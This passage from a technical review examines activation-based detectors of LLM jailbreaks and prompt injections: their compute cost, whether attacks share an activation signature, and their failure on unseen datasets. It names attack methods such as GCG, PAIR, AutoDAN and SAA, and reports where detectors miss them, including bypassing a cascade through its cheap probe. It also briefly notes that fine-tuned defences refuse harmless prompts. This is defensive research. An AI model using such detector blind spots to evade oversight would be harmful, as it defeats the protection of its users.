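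The third variant was worth the extra computation. With two variants, NeuroArmor failed to block 2.40% of attacks and blocked 36.10% of harmless prompts. With three, these rates were 1.57% and 22.05%. Using five barely changed either rate, so the fourth and fifth passes would have been wasted.

A search that needs few operations can still be slow. For images, the version of SALLIE that reads Gemma 3 searches the stored activations at 17 layers without shortening them first. This takes roughly 6 billion operations, fewer than the model needs to process a single token, but it took 1,024 milliseconds because it ran on a CPU. In the same team's text test, running the model on 1,000 tokens and doing a much smaller search took 217 milliseconds in total. Shortening the image activations to 64 numbers with PCA cut the search time to under 50 milliseconds, with almost no loss of accuracy.

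On text prompts of 1,000 tokens, SALLIE took 217 milliseconds with Gemma 3, 260 with SmolVLM2 and 712 with Phi-3.5. These times include the model's pass over the prompt, which an operator needs anyway if the same model writes the answer. JailGuard, a defence that generates eight replies to altered versions of each input, took a median of about 12.9 seconds. The timings come from different serving environments, so the ratio between them is only approximate.

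If a separate classifier judges the finished reply, the operator must either hold the reply back until the check finishes or risk showing the user harmful text. A probe can score each token as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a separate classifier would add at least one pass of delay when used this way, whereas a probe would run alongside the model.

### Detectors that use gradients

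GradSafe computes the gradients that training the model to reply "Sure" to a prompt would produce, then compares them with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. A full gradient takes about three times as much computation as reading the prompt, all before the model begins its answer. The computer also has to store intermediate results from every layer until the backward pass reaches them.

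This overhead is large for the reduction of 1.3 percentage points in attack success that Hong and colleagues measured. But GradSafe needs very few reference prompts, which could help an operator who has no collection of attacks.

Gradient Cuff estimates a gradient without a backward pass. It samples several replies to a prompt and counts the refusals. It then shifts the prompt's embeddings slightly in random directions and samples more replies. A jailbreak should be close to the boundary between compliance and refusal, so small shifts should change its refusal rate more than a harmless prompt's.

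The method would generate 110 replies if it sampled ten for the original prompt and ten for each of ten shifted versions. If most of the ten replies to the original prompt are refusals, it rejects the prompt immediately. Harmless prompts, which make up nearly all of a normal service's traffic, go through the whole procedure. The model can generate the replies in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the computation.

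### AlignTree

In *AlignTree*, Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) tried to extract more information from the forward pass that the model makes anyway. Their detector uses two sets of measurements from that pass. The first is the projection of the last token's activation at every layer onto the refusal direction, which gives 32 numbers for a model with 32 layers. The second comes from support vector machines, classifiers that compare an activation with stored examples and can draw a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

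The team trained one such classifier for each layer at each of eight tokens (the first three and last five of the prompt) and kept the best ones. For a 32-layer model, this means training 256 classifiers and using 16. Those 16 produce 48 numbers, which a random forest, a set of 50 small decision trees, combines into one score. If each of the 16 classifiers stored 1,000 examples, together they would add about 1.2% to the computation needed to process a single token.

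Goren and colleagues compared AlignTree's overhead with that of other defences by counting extra model runs. They also timed each defence on sets of 100 prompts. These are the times for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmless questions, PIQA (practical common sense) and ARC-Challenge (science):

| Defence | Extra model runs | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text | 0 | 18 s | 59 s |
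| AlignTree | 0 | 22 s | 37 s |
| SelfDefense, in which the model judges its own reply | 2 | 95 s | 104 s |
| AutoDefense, in which several model agents discuss the reply | 20 | 86 s | 292 s |
| SmoothLLM, which answers altered copies of the prompt | 10 | 407 s | 456 s |

The number of runs doesn't reliably predict how long a defence takes. AutoDefense, for example, uses twice as many runs as SmoothLLM but finished much sooner. Harmless questions are a fairer test of speed than attacks, because a detector that blocks an attack saves the time of writing a reply. On attacks refined by another model (PAIR), AlignTree took 128 seconds, while the perplexity filter, which stopped almost none of them, took 270.

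AlignTree adds some delay, but the size is uncertain. Goren and colleagues call its overhead "minimal" in their abstract but the increase in running time "non-negligible" in their conclusion. A version that used only the refusal direction took 60 seconds on ARC-Challenge, compared with 37 for the full detector, even though the full detector does more work. Something else, such as the length of the replies, must have affected the times more than the detector did. For AlignTree with Gemma 3 12B on PIQA, the paper reports 640 seconds in a chart but 988 in a later table.

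The saving in time did not come at the expense of weak protection, except against some prompt injections. The table shows attack success rates without and with AlignTree:

| Model | Requests for malware | Prompt injections | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 91% → 4% | 50% → 41% | 51% → 6% | 48% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% → 5% | 43% → 18% | 14% → 9% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% → 10% | 50% → 40% | 36% → 10% | 6% → 1% |

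AutoDefense let through at most 5% of the prompt injections on these models, so its extra computation had some benefit. AlignTree's training data included other examples of PAIR and AutoDAN, which probably helped it against those attacks. The curved boundaries helped on Qwen, where a version with straight boundaries let 61% of the malware requests succeed. On Gemma, straight boundaries worked slightly better.

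AlignTree did not increase refusals on any of the four sets of harmless questions. But these questions all tested common sense, science or reading and looked nothing like attacks, so the results do not show how often AlignTree would block a harmless question about a dangerous subject. Goren and colleagues also note that each model needs its own classifier, and that the results depend heavily on how well the model's developer has already trained it to refuse.

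### Retraining one layer

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether Anthropic could replace a separate classifier with a detector that reuses the protected model's own computation. They report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the inputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. They compared separate classifiers of several sizes with probes, and with copies of the protected model with only the last layer or layers retrained. All the detectors read only the prompt.

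The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 variations on dangerous biological questions, some disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. Another 2,500 were attacks by human testers that had produced a harmful answer from a model. The team scored the detectors by recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, weighting the ranges 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10% equally.

Retraining a single layer gave slightly better results than a separate classifier that uses about 25% as much computation as the main model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the results. The retrained copy of the model shares all its earlier layers with the protected model, so those layers only have to run once. The retrained layer is separate from the one that produces the answer, so the training cannot damage ordinary replies.

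The cheapest useful detector was a probe that scores every token and keeps a moving average:

new average = 0.5 × score of this token + 0.5 × previous average

The final score is the highest moving average in the prompt. If the token scores were 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the averages would be 0, 0.45, 0.675 and 0.3375, and the final score would be 0.675. Using the highest average keeps the rest of a long prompt from diluting the score of a short dangerous passage. A probe that read the mean activation of the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute and worse than one that used 9%.

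Anthropic did not publish how much computation these methods actually add, because the figures depend on confidential details of the model. As an illustration, the study assumes that the probe adds 0.1% and the retrained layer 4.25%. Judging by the arithmetic above, the probe's figure is, if anything, too high.

The proportion of extra computation the retrained layer needs depends on the length of the prompt. The detector appends a question of more than 90 words, asking whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and the protected model has to process it. This adds little work to a prompt of several thousand tokens but would roughly double the work for a prompt of 100 tokens.

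The study also tested cascades, with an expensive classifier as the second stage:

total cost = cost of first stage + share of prompts passed on × cost of second stage

If the probe sent 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the total computation would be 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's, compared with 100% for running the classifier on every prompt. Cunningham and colleagues report that the best cascades reduce computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance on their test set.

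An attacker could change that result by getting past only the probe, because a prompt that the probe misses never reaches the classifier that needs more computation. The human testers had attacked other Claude models and did not know about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues call for tests with attackers who target the detectors directly.

### Which methods are expensive?

Probes, edits that add or remove a direction, and outlier detectors that reuse the activations of the normal pass add well under 1% to the computation on a typical prompt. Any noticeable delay is likely to come from slow software or from running them on the wrong chip. Nearest-neighbour detectors also add little computation if the designer shortens the stored activations or keeps few of them.

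The complaint that these defences need too much computation is partly fair for methods that make additional passes over the prompt. NeuroArmor's 20% overhead is acceptable for some services but a substantial expense for a large one. GradSafe needs about as much computation as three passes for each prompt. The complaint is entirely fair for Gradient Cuff, because the model must generate many replies to every harmless prompt.

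Many defences that work only on text also add considerable time or memory use. SmoothLLM took about 4 seconds for each harmless PIQA question, compared with 0.2 for AlignTree. Xu and colleagues found that Aligner, which rewrites the model's replies, added 29.68 seconds. Llama Guard, a separate text classifier, added 0.82 seconds and 15.3 GB of memory. A model retrained with circuit breakers added only 0.21 seconds, and its developer has to do the training only once.

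Hidden State Guard added 3.23 seconds and 5.9 GB in the same test, although Xu and colleagues describe the overhead of such filters as minimal. Nearly all of that comes from running a second model, which an operator who can read the protected model's own activations would not need. A customer of a closed model cannot use a detector that reads activations without running a second model.

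## Do different attacks leave the same mark on a model's activations?

Examples of attacks are the hardest data for a defender to collect, so it matters whether a defence needs examples of every kind. A direction or detector built on one kind of jailbreak will also work on the others if they all change a model's activations in the same way. If each kind changes them differently, defenders need examples of each, and a new kind will get through until someone has collected some.

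### Stopping one attack with a vector from another

The best-known evidence for a shared mark comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, in which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. For each kind that worked well, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer, with and without the jailbreak. They subtracted the activation without the jailbreak from the activation with it for each request, then averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector".

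They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each kind and subtracted one vector from the activations at every token while the model answered. Without the edit, all these jailbreaks worked. The table shows how many still worked with it, averaged over all kinds:

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 0% | 0% | 0% | no vector |
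| Role-play as an amoral character (AIM) | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Request placed among harmless tasks | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The GCG result is the most surprising, because those suffixes look like gibberish and differ from one request to the next. The random vector also stopped about a third of the jailbreaks, but sometimes only by breaking the reply, while the jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal. When the team instead added the jailbreak vectors to undisguised requests, Vicuna 13B gave harmful answers to between 34% and 83% of them, compared with 3% for a random vector.

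Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks did make the activations less similar to a harmfulness direction, but the size of the drop in similarity did not predict success. One role-play attack worked 97% of the time on Qwen although it lowered the similarity relatively little.

The vectors also resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the vectors start from the same undisguised requests. Suppose that each activation has three numbers, that undisguised harmful requests lie at (1, 0, 0), and that two kinds of attack move them to (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vectors are then (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even though the attacks end up in unrelated places. Similarities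 of about 0.5 are therefore to be expected if the attacks lie as far from one another as from the undisguised requests. The paper's PCA plots are consistent with this, since the differences formed a separate cluster for each kind of jailbreak, including GCG.

### Where the attacks end up

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, studied where attacks move a model's activations on a larger scale. They ran Vicuna 7B on 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 undisguised harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods. They then mapped the last token's activations in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between points as closely as possible.

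The undisguised harmful prompts formed a compact cluster, and the jailbreaks lay outside it from the early layers onwards. In the middle layers, the jailbreaks came closer to the harmless prompts but mostly formed distinct regions with little overlap, although the paper sometimes describes them as moving into the harmless region. For the attacks the paper plots, less than 40% of the activations lay inside a sphere that contained 80% of those from undisguised harmful prompts.

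Earlier studies disagreed about where jailbreaks lie in a model's activations, which Gao and colleagues attribute to small samples. In a late layer, jailbreaks appeared close to harmless prompts when the team used 60 prompts of each type, but separated from both harmless and harmful prompts when it used 500. The team also repeated an analysis from Jailbreak Antidote, where attacks had appeared between the two groups, and found that with more prompts they clustered on the harmful side. That comparison provides little evidence about which group the attacks are closer to, because it used t-SNE, a mapping method that distorts distances between groups.

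The researchers also shifted the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. Vicuna refused more than 99% of these prompts before the shift, but refusals fell sharply once the shift exceeded a certain distance, which was larger in deeper layers. An attack may therefore not need to move activations to any particular place, as long as it moves them out of the region where the model refuses. However, the researchers counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of these replies may have been nonsense.

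### Pulling activations back

From these findings, Gao and colleagues derived a defence that pulls extreme values back towards the average. At a few layers, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) replaces some of an activation's coordinates *x* with

*x*′ = *α* tanh(*β*(*x* − *μ*)) + *μ*

where *μ* is the average coordinate at that layer, *α* and *β* set the strength, and tanh is a function that rises almost in a straight line near 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. With *μ* = 0 and *α* = *β* = 1, a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.197, while a coordinate of 3 becomes 0.995.

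A search program chooses the layers and strengths. It maximises a score weighted 80% on the share of attacks refused and 20% on the share of layers left unchanged. It mostly chose early and middle layers, which the team took as further evidence that jailbreaks act there. But the search started with layers 2 and 12, and on Llama 2 it ended with the same two.

During the search, the program saw only one kind of attack, a single GCG suffix appended to many requests. The other attacks therefore test whether the defence transfers. These are the shares of attacks that Vicuna 7B refused:

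| Attack | Without ABD | With ABD |
|---|---|---|
| One suffix for all requests (used in the search) | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| A separate suffix for each request (GCG) | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| COLD-Attack suffixes | 59.9% | 98.0% |
| Suffixes written by a trained model (AdvPrompter) | 82.1% | 97.7% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| Readable prompts from an automated search (AutoDAN) | 2.5% | 20.8% |

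ABD transferred well to other suffixes and to PAIR, but not to AutoDAN. In a smaller test of 50 requests, Vicuna with ABD refused 76% of PAIR attacks, 44% of AutoDAN attacks and 58% of attacks that wrap the request in nested stories. The abstract's average of over 98% matches the results for Llama 2, which refused 98% of AutoDAN attacks even without a defence.

After the edit, all the jailbreak activations lay inside the sphere around the harmful prompts. This does not show that the model now represented the jailbreaks as harmful, because squeezing coordinates towards their average would bring almost any activation closer to the centre. Most AutoDAN attacks still worked even though their activations were inside the sphere.

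### Predicting the success of an unfamiliar attack

The main evidence against a shared mark comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024), which applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and reported 10,800 attempts. That is 300 more than 35 × 300, so the total may include the undisguised requests. The team trained probes on the last token's activations to predict whether each attempt would succeed.

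When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on two others, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of the ten most successful methods was then left out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was usually below 70%. Many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. All types of probe did better on Ministral 8B. On the other models, neural networks that could draw curved boundaries did not solve the problem.

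Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, although they acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature. The probes may also have learned to recognise each attack method and predict its usual result. This could work fairly well because success rates differed between methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. But it would not help with a method the probe had never seen.

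Predicting whether an attack will succeed is also a different task from detecting it. A jailbreak that the model refuses is a negative example for these probes, but a detector should still flag it. The probes' poor transfer is a reason for caution about detectors, but it doesn't directly show that detectors fail on new attacks.

### Image-based attacks

Researchers have since tested detectors on many kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. The strongest results come from models that accept images. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a detector called LoD without using any jailbreaks. They first trained a linear probe at every layer on 100 harmless and 100 undisguised harmful inputs. Each probe estimates the probability that an input is harmful, so every input produces a list of probabilities,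 one per layer.

A small neural network then learns to compress and rebuild the lists for harmless inputs. A large error in rebuilding a list triggers an alarm, as with PCA reconstruction error. The list for an attack typically lies between those for harmless and undisguised harmful inputs, which suggests that different attacks leave some signs of harm in the layers before the output.

The team tested LoD with five attacks on three models. Some of the attacks openly manipulate the text or the picture, and others make small, optimised changes to the picture's pixels. LoD's average AUROC was 0.9999 on every model. When the team replaced the harmless test inputs with ones from another collection, the averages fell to between 0.97 and 0.98, and the lowest score for any single attack was 0.89. Some of the near-perfect separation must therefore have come from the original harmless inputs being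 easy to tell apart from attacks.

Other detectors that read the same models did much worse on some attacks. HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a refusal direction, had an AUROC of 0.998 for one attack on the LLaVA model and 0.45 for another. GradSafe scored 1.00 on that second attack but 0.06 on a third. LoD's average AUROC also fell below 0.5 when Liang and colleagues gave its second stage raw activations instead of the probabilities from the first-stage probes. The attacks may leave a common mark, but a detector can easily fail to isolate it.

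### Twelve kinds of text attack

The two clearest claims that text attacks leave a common mark are from 2026. Kadali and Papalexakis found consistent traces of jailbreaks in several models, including one that doesn't use the usual transformer design. But they used jailbreaks collected from the internet and left out GCG and PAIR, so their evidence is more about transfer between models than between attacks.

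Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect all jailbreaks to follow a path from harmful neighbours to harmless ones, and they based their detector MTK on this path. On Llama 2 7B, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks, and its score varied little between them, although its reference prompts included no jailbreaks.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, retested MTK on twelve families of attack. They set its threshold so that it would flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users. It then caught these shares of five of the families:

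| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a searched suffix (SAA) | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Request translated into Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| PAIR | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |

Every entry in this table has an AUROC of at least 0.85. On Llama 2, the AUROC for SAA was 0.94, but MTK caught only 11% of the SAA prompts. Their scores were very similar, most of them just below the threshold. A threshold that flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts instead of 5.4% would have caught every SAA prompt.

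SAA prompts do not follow the proposed path either. On the two Llama models and Vicuna, they had fewer harmful prompts near them than ordinary harmless prompts did. MTK can flag them only because having so few is also unusual. On the Llama models, the suffix caused the low count. Across 850 different requests with SAA applied, MTK caught 0.7% on Llama 3 with the suffix and 97% without it.

Tehabsim and colleagues then tried to close the gap by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA. They averaged the results over three sets of references. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. Adding the same number of ordinary harmful prompts changed neither figure much. On Mistral, the SAA-style prompts reduced detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the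 other families from 47% to 10%, so adding examples of a new attack can weaken the defence, even against that attack.

MTK's method of ranking neighbours may partly explain its poor results, so the team also trained an ordinary linear probe on MTK's reference prompts, which included none of the twelve attack families. With the target at 5%, the probe caught 40% to 71% of attacks on average, depending on the model. It caught almost no SAA prompts on Llama 2, Llama 3 or Vicuna, and 47% on Mistral. A simple filter for improbable text caught every SAA prompt on the Llama models and Mistral. With the target at 1%, no detector that used the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

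Ball and colleagues excluded attacks that unfold over several turns, and Gao and colleagues and the later tests used single prompts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about multi-turn attacks, which might leave a different mark.

### Why an edit can work on attacks that a detector misses

The two sides need not contradict each other. In the three-number example, suppose harmless prompts lie at (0, 0, 0) and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 0.5. It refuses undisguised harmful requests at (1, 0, 0) and answers attacks at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the first attack's vector, (−1, 1, 0), from the second attack gives (1, −1, 1), which the model refuses, so a vector computed from one attack can stop a different one.

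A probe trained to separate the first attack from harmless prompts would learn to rely on the second number. The second attack scores 0 there, as a harmless prompt does, so the probe would miss it. The edit would still work on the second attack because it adds the mark of an undisguised request to every prompt. It would therefore also move a harmless prompt to (1, −1, 0) and make the model refuse it.

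Attacks may also share a weak signal, as the results for LoD suggest. Suppose the first number averages 0 for harmless prompts and 0.3 for all attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the values in each group are normally distributed, a detector that uses this number has an AUROC of about 0.86. It catches 44% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and 20% at a 1% false positive rate. Adding 1 to the first number would still make the model refuse nearly every attack, but it would also make the model refuse nearly every harmless prompt.

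This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies derived a vector and a probe from the same attack and compared them on a different one. In the closest test, by Kirch and colleagues, edits guided by probes made models refuse more harmful requests, even though similar probes had failed on unfamiliar attacks. But the probes guiding the edits were trained on all the attack methods, and the test used undisguised requests.

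If the explanation is right, a gated defence cannot rely on the edit's good transfer, because its gate is itself a detector.

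## Do detectors recognise attacks from data they were not trained on?

The inputs a detector receives in use can differ from its training data in three ways. They may come from a new dataset, with familiar kinds of request but different sources, style and format. They may belong to a new type of attack, such as instructions hidden in e-mails when the detector was trained only on role-play. Or they may come from an adaptive attacker, who studies the detector and searches for prompts it misses. Researchers call poor detection in any of these cases a failure to generalise, but a detector may work on one kind of input and not another.

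The previous section covered tests on new types of attack, using attack methods left out of training. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that probes with near-perfect scores on familiar data can fail completely on a new dataset, even though the requests are of a familiar kind.

### Training on one harmful and one harmless collection

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

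The team then tested the probes on three collections that were absent from the training data. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests, and Dolly contains ordinary instructions. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, another collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the share of each new collection that the probes flagged for three of the models:

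| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

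None of the 14 probes flagged more than 30.5% of HarmBench. Nine of them flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench, so a badly placed threshold was not the only problem with those nine.

These collections consist mainly of plain harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the experiment tests transfer to a new dataset, not to a new type of attack. Models with good safety training refuse most such requests anyway, so it matters less if a probe misses them than if it misses successful jailbreaks.

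### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes were responding to wording. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases, on the same pairs of collections. Most were more than 95% accurate on familiar data, and the worst reached 84%. A detector can therefore pass the usual test using vocabulary alone, although this result doesn't show that the probes did so.

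In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, depending on the model and the training data. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their meaning, the share classified correctly rose from 21–37% to 83–100%.

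A small example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that the first number in an activation reflects harm and the second reflects phrasing. All the harmful training prompts lie at (1, 3) and all the harmless ones at (−1, −3). A linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between the two groups adds the first number to three times the second, and flags the prompt if the total is above 0:

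| Prompt | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar phrasing | (1, 3) | 10 | Flagged |
| Harmful, from a collection with other phrasing | (1, −3) | −8 | Missed |
| Harmless rewrite with the harmful prompts' phrasing | (−1, 3) | 8 | Flagged |
| The same rewrite after paraphrasing | (−1, −3) | −10 | Passed |

In the real data, the difference in phrasing might be that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would miss most of AdvBench.

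The paraphrasing test covered only the harmless rewrites. If the probes depend on phrasing, they should also miss paraphrased harmful requests, which would be the more dangerous error. Wang and colleagues also found that the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". They attribute this to trigger words, but many such prompts are also phrased like harmful questions, so the result does not separate the effects of vocabulary and phrasing.

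Changing the probe did not fix these errors. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all missed most of AdvBench, and neural-network probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites, as linear ones did. The models did far better when the team asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The team did not report the models' answers for the harmless rewrites, which would have been a harder test.

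In plots of the first two principal components, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell into the same cluster. Wang and colleagues conclude that structure influences the activations more than meaning does. A later component could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which a plot of only the first two would not show.

The study's main limitation is that it trains probes on only two collections, which differ in many ways, so the training data can't show which difference matters. If harmful prompts at (1, −3) and harmless ones at (−1, 3) were added to the training data in the example, the best classifier would use only the first number and get all four cases right. The results therefore show what happens with narrow training data, but not whether more varied data would help.

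### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, used much more varied data. The 18 combined datasets contain about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. They cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, along with ordinary e-mails, questions and instructions. The probe was again a linear classifier on the last layer, this time reading the last token of the user's message.

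In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the samples, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. Every dataset has samples in all five parts, so the probe has always trained on other samples from the same dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password game, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

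The two procedures gave these AUROCs:

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model give 16.9. The gap does not show up on official test sets, because they usually come from the same source as the training samples. On Llama, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the official test sets of six datasets. For one of these datasets, a collection of prompt injections, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training.

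Part of the gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes to calculate the leave-one-out AUROC. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, a harmless input scored by the first may rank above an attack scored by the second, even if each probe ranks its own inputs correctly. This matters less in ordinary cross-validation, where all five probes train on nearly the same mixture of data. But pooling cannot explain the whole gap, since the probe also did badly within some individual datasets. Its AUROC was 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in e-mails, code and tables.

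Performance varied enormously between datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama probes caught these shares of attacks from datasets that were missing from their training data:

| Dataset | What it contains | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of agents' tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
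| LLMail | Instructions hidden in e-mails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests | 42.8% |

For the same model, Wang and colleagues' probes detected at most 42% of AdvBench prompts and 29% of HarmBench prompts. Fomin's probe did better, and its more varied training data probably explains much of the improvement, although the two studies also differ in other ways. It still missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts.

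The same kind of probe can also work on one model and fail on another. The probe for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks that the Llama probe caught easily. The best token to read also varied by attack. When Fomin moved the Llama probe from the user's last token to the last token before the reply, its detection rate rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on LLMail. Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before the reply mostly reflect whether the model refuses. This may explain the drop on LLMail, because an instruction hidden in an e-mail may not lead to a refusal.

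More complex classifiers did not help on Llama. A small neural network had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. Fomin also tried a classifier that compares an input's Mahalanobis distances from the average malicious and average harmless activations. When trained without the harmless Enron e-mails, it flagged 7% of them, compared with 17% for the linear probe. But it caught only 34% of LLMail's hidden instructions.

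### Dataset shortcuts

A dataset shortcut is a feature that helps a detector only because it reveals which dataset an input came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless inputs, so a probe can classify those inputs correctly just by recognising the dataset's format. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the last layer's activations. It was 89.1% accurate, compared with about 6% for guessing.

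To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which 47 are active for a typical token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or e-mail formatting. Fomin trained a linear probe on these features, first with all datasets and then with each one left out, and calculated how well each feature kept its weight:

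retention = lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4 in the full probe. If its weight is 3.6 when the probe is trained without AdvBench but 0.12 when it is trained without one collection of prompt injections, its retention is 0.12 ÷ 4 = 0.03. Fomin found a real feature with a retention of 0.03. It was active more often on attacks than on harmless inputs, but nearly all its weight depended on a single dataset.

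Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama (28%) were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). Llama's share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with one of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious inputs as on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look useful.

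Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap accounted for six shortcuts, and it supplies nearly all the password attacks in the benchmark. A feature that detects requests for a password would therefore lose its weight without Mosscap, even though a detector could sensibly use it. But every Mosscap prompt also contains the same system message with the same password, and a feature that recognised this message would be useless elsewhere. Both features would have low retention, so the measure can't be used to distinguish them.

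Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe lowered its average AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test.

Defences that retrain the model can also learn shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Moving a harmless task to the end of the prompt raised the share of refusals from below 10% to as much as 90%, and inserting one token common in attacks increased needless refusals by up to 50%.

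### Attempts to close the gap

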